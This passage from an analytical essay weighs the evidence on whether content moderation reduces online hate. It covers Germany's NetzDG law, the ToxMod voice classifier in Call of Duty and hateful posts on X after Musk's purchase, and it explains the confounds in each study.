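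Andres and Slivko found that tweets about migration and religion became modestly less hateful in Germany relative to Austria. For example, suppose the average hate score of tweets about migration falls from 0.30 to 0.26 in Germany and from 0.30 to 0.28 in Austria. Something other than the law has apparently lowered both scores by 0.02, so the estimated effect of the law is the remaining 0.02 of Germany's 0.04 drop.

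This method assumes that the two countries would otherwise have changed in the same way. That is doubtful, because the Freedom Party joined Austria's government in December 2017, two weeks before the law came fully into force. Its followers may have become calmer after winning or angrier about compromises. The AfD had entered the German parliament only a few months earlier. The comparison could also understate the effect, because Germans and Austrians read and answer each other's tweets, and a milder tone in Germany may have spread to Austria.

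Jiménez-Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, also found that posts became less hateful after the law. They then compared German towns where far-right social media was popular with towns where it wasn't, and found that anti-refugee hate crimes fell by about 1% more for each additional standard deviation of far-right social media use. The effect is small, but it concerns physical attacks, so a classifier's errors can't produce it. The main risk is that these towns differed in other ways. Attacks on refugees were already declining from their peak in 2015 and 2016, and they may have declined more in the places that had had the most attacks, with or without the law.

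The two studies offer some evidence that pressure on a whole platform can reduce visible hate, but neither isolates the effect of automated filtering or any other particular tool. The law made companies respond to complaints, which they did partly by hiring reviewers. The law was also widely publicized, so some Germans may have written more carefully because they feared prosecution, although its fines applied to companies. A lower average could mean that people wrote less hate or that Twitter deleted more of it before anyone could count it.

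### Voice chat in Call of Duty

The introduction of ToxMod, the classifier behind the data on contagion in Call of Duty, is a more direct test of automation. Its maker, Modulate, designed it to detect abuse in live speech and report it to the game's publisher, Activision, which decides on any penalty. Activision first tried ToxMod in North America in August 2023 and extended it to most of the world that November, with the release of Modern Warfare III. The two companies have since reported that players' exposure to toxic speech fell by 25% to 50%.

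A fall of this size is plausible. A muted player can't abuse anyone by voice, so if a small group does most of the swearing, muting them quickly removes much of the abuse. Penalized players may also behave better afterward, as Li and colleagues found for earlier penalties in the same series.

But these figures compare one period with another, and the number of people who hear abuse can fall for reasons unrelated to moderation. Suppose 4 million people use voice chat when a game comes out and one in ten of them, or 400,000, hears severe abuse. If half of all users have switched voice chat off or stopped playing three months later, and abuse is just as common among the rest, only 200,000 hear it. The number of people exposed has halved, but behaviour hasn't improved. If people switched voice chat off because of the abuse, the drop could be mistaken for evidence that moderation worked when it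 was a result of moderation failing.

A new release makes changes in who is playing more likely. The people who play in the first weeks differ from those still playing in spring, and a free weekend or a new competitive mode can change the mix again. Measuring exposure to abuse per hour of voice chat and following the same players over time would make the results more convincing.

The companies also used the classifier to measure its own success, so some of the fall may be abuse that players had learned to disguise, as in the Facebook deletion study. Modulate sells the product and Activision has paid for it, so both benefit from a good result and can choose not to publish a bad one. The figures may still be accurate, and Activision could test them by turning enforcement on in a random half of its matchmaking regions and having people listen to a sample of recordings from both halves. Its first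 trial, which covered only North America, would have allowed a simpler comparison with similar players elsewhere.

### X after its change of owner

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022. He cut its staff heavily, reinstated many suspended accounts and later renamed it X. Within weeks of the purchase, Musk said hate speech was getting fewer views, while outside researchers found more hateful posts.

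The longest independent series comes from Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*. They tracked hateful posts in English from the start of 2022 to June 2023 and found that the weekly rate was about 50% higher after Musk bought the platform than in the months before. Racist, homophobic and transphobic posts all increased, and likes on hateful posts doubled. The increase lasted until at least May 2023, so it was probably more than a few weeks of provocation by people testing the new owner.

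However, the increase began shortly before Musk took over, and Hickey and colleagues warn against attributing it to any particular policy. Users had known since April that he intended to buy the company and loosen its moderation, so some may have acted on that expectation. Others may have been reacting to the news, including the American midterm elections that November. There is no unchanged version of Twitter to compare with, and the staff cuts, reinstatements and ranking changes all happened within a few months.

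Musk's statement and the researchers' findings could both be true, because he described views and they counted posts. The doubling of likes makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, and outsiders had no reliable count of views from before the purchase.

The share of posts that are hateful can also rise because other users leave. If users write a million posts a day and 3,000 are hateful, the share is 0.30%. If people who write 200,000 harmless posts a day then move to another site, the share rises to 0.375%, an increase of a quarter, although nobody is writing more hate. People who dislike abuse are probably the most likely to leave when it increases, so a small initial rise could grow. The reverse can happen when a platform tightens its rules and its angriest users leave. This reduces abuse on the platform but not necessarily across the internet, since users may post elsewhere instead,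 and in the browser experiment some of the time people spent did move elsewhere.

There is less evidence after 2023, because X ended the free access to data on which much of this research had relied. More recent studies tend to cover a few accounts over a short time. Christopher's *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* describes research by CCDH, now the Center for Countering Digital Harm, which found that wishes of harm and violent threats against ten candidates on X rose fivefold in the weeks before the 2026 midterm elections. The researchers found hundreds of replies calling for violence, but the increase is not a very useful measure of X's moderation, because candidates in close races get more replies of every kind as an election approaches. Repeating Tonneau and colleagues' random sample of a full day's tweets would give a much better comparison, because they took theirs five weeks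 before Musk bought the company.
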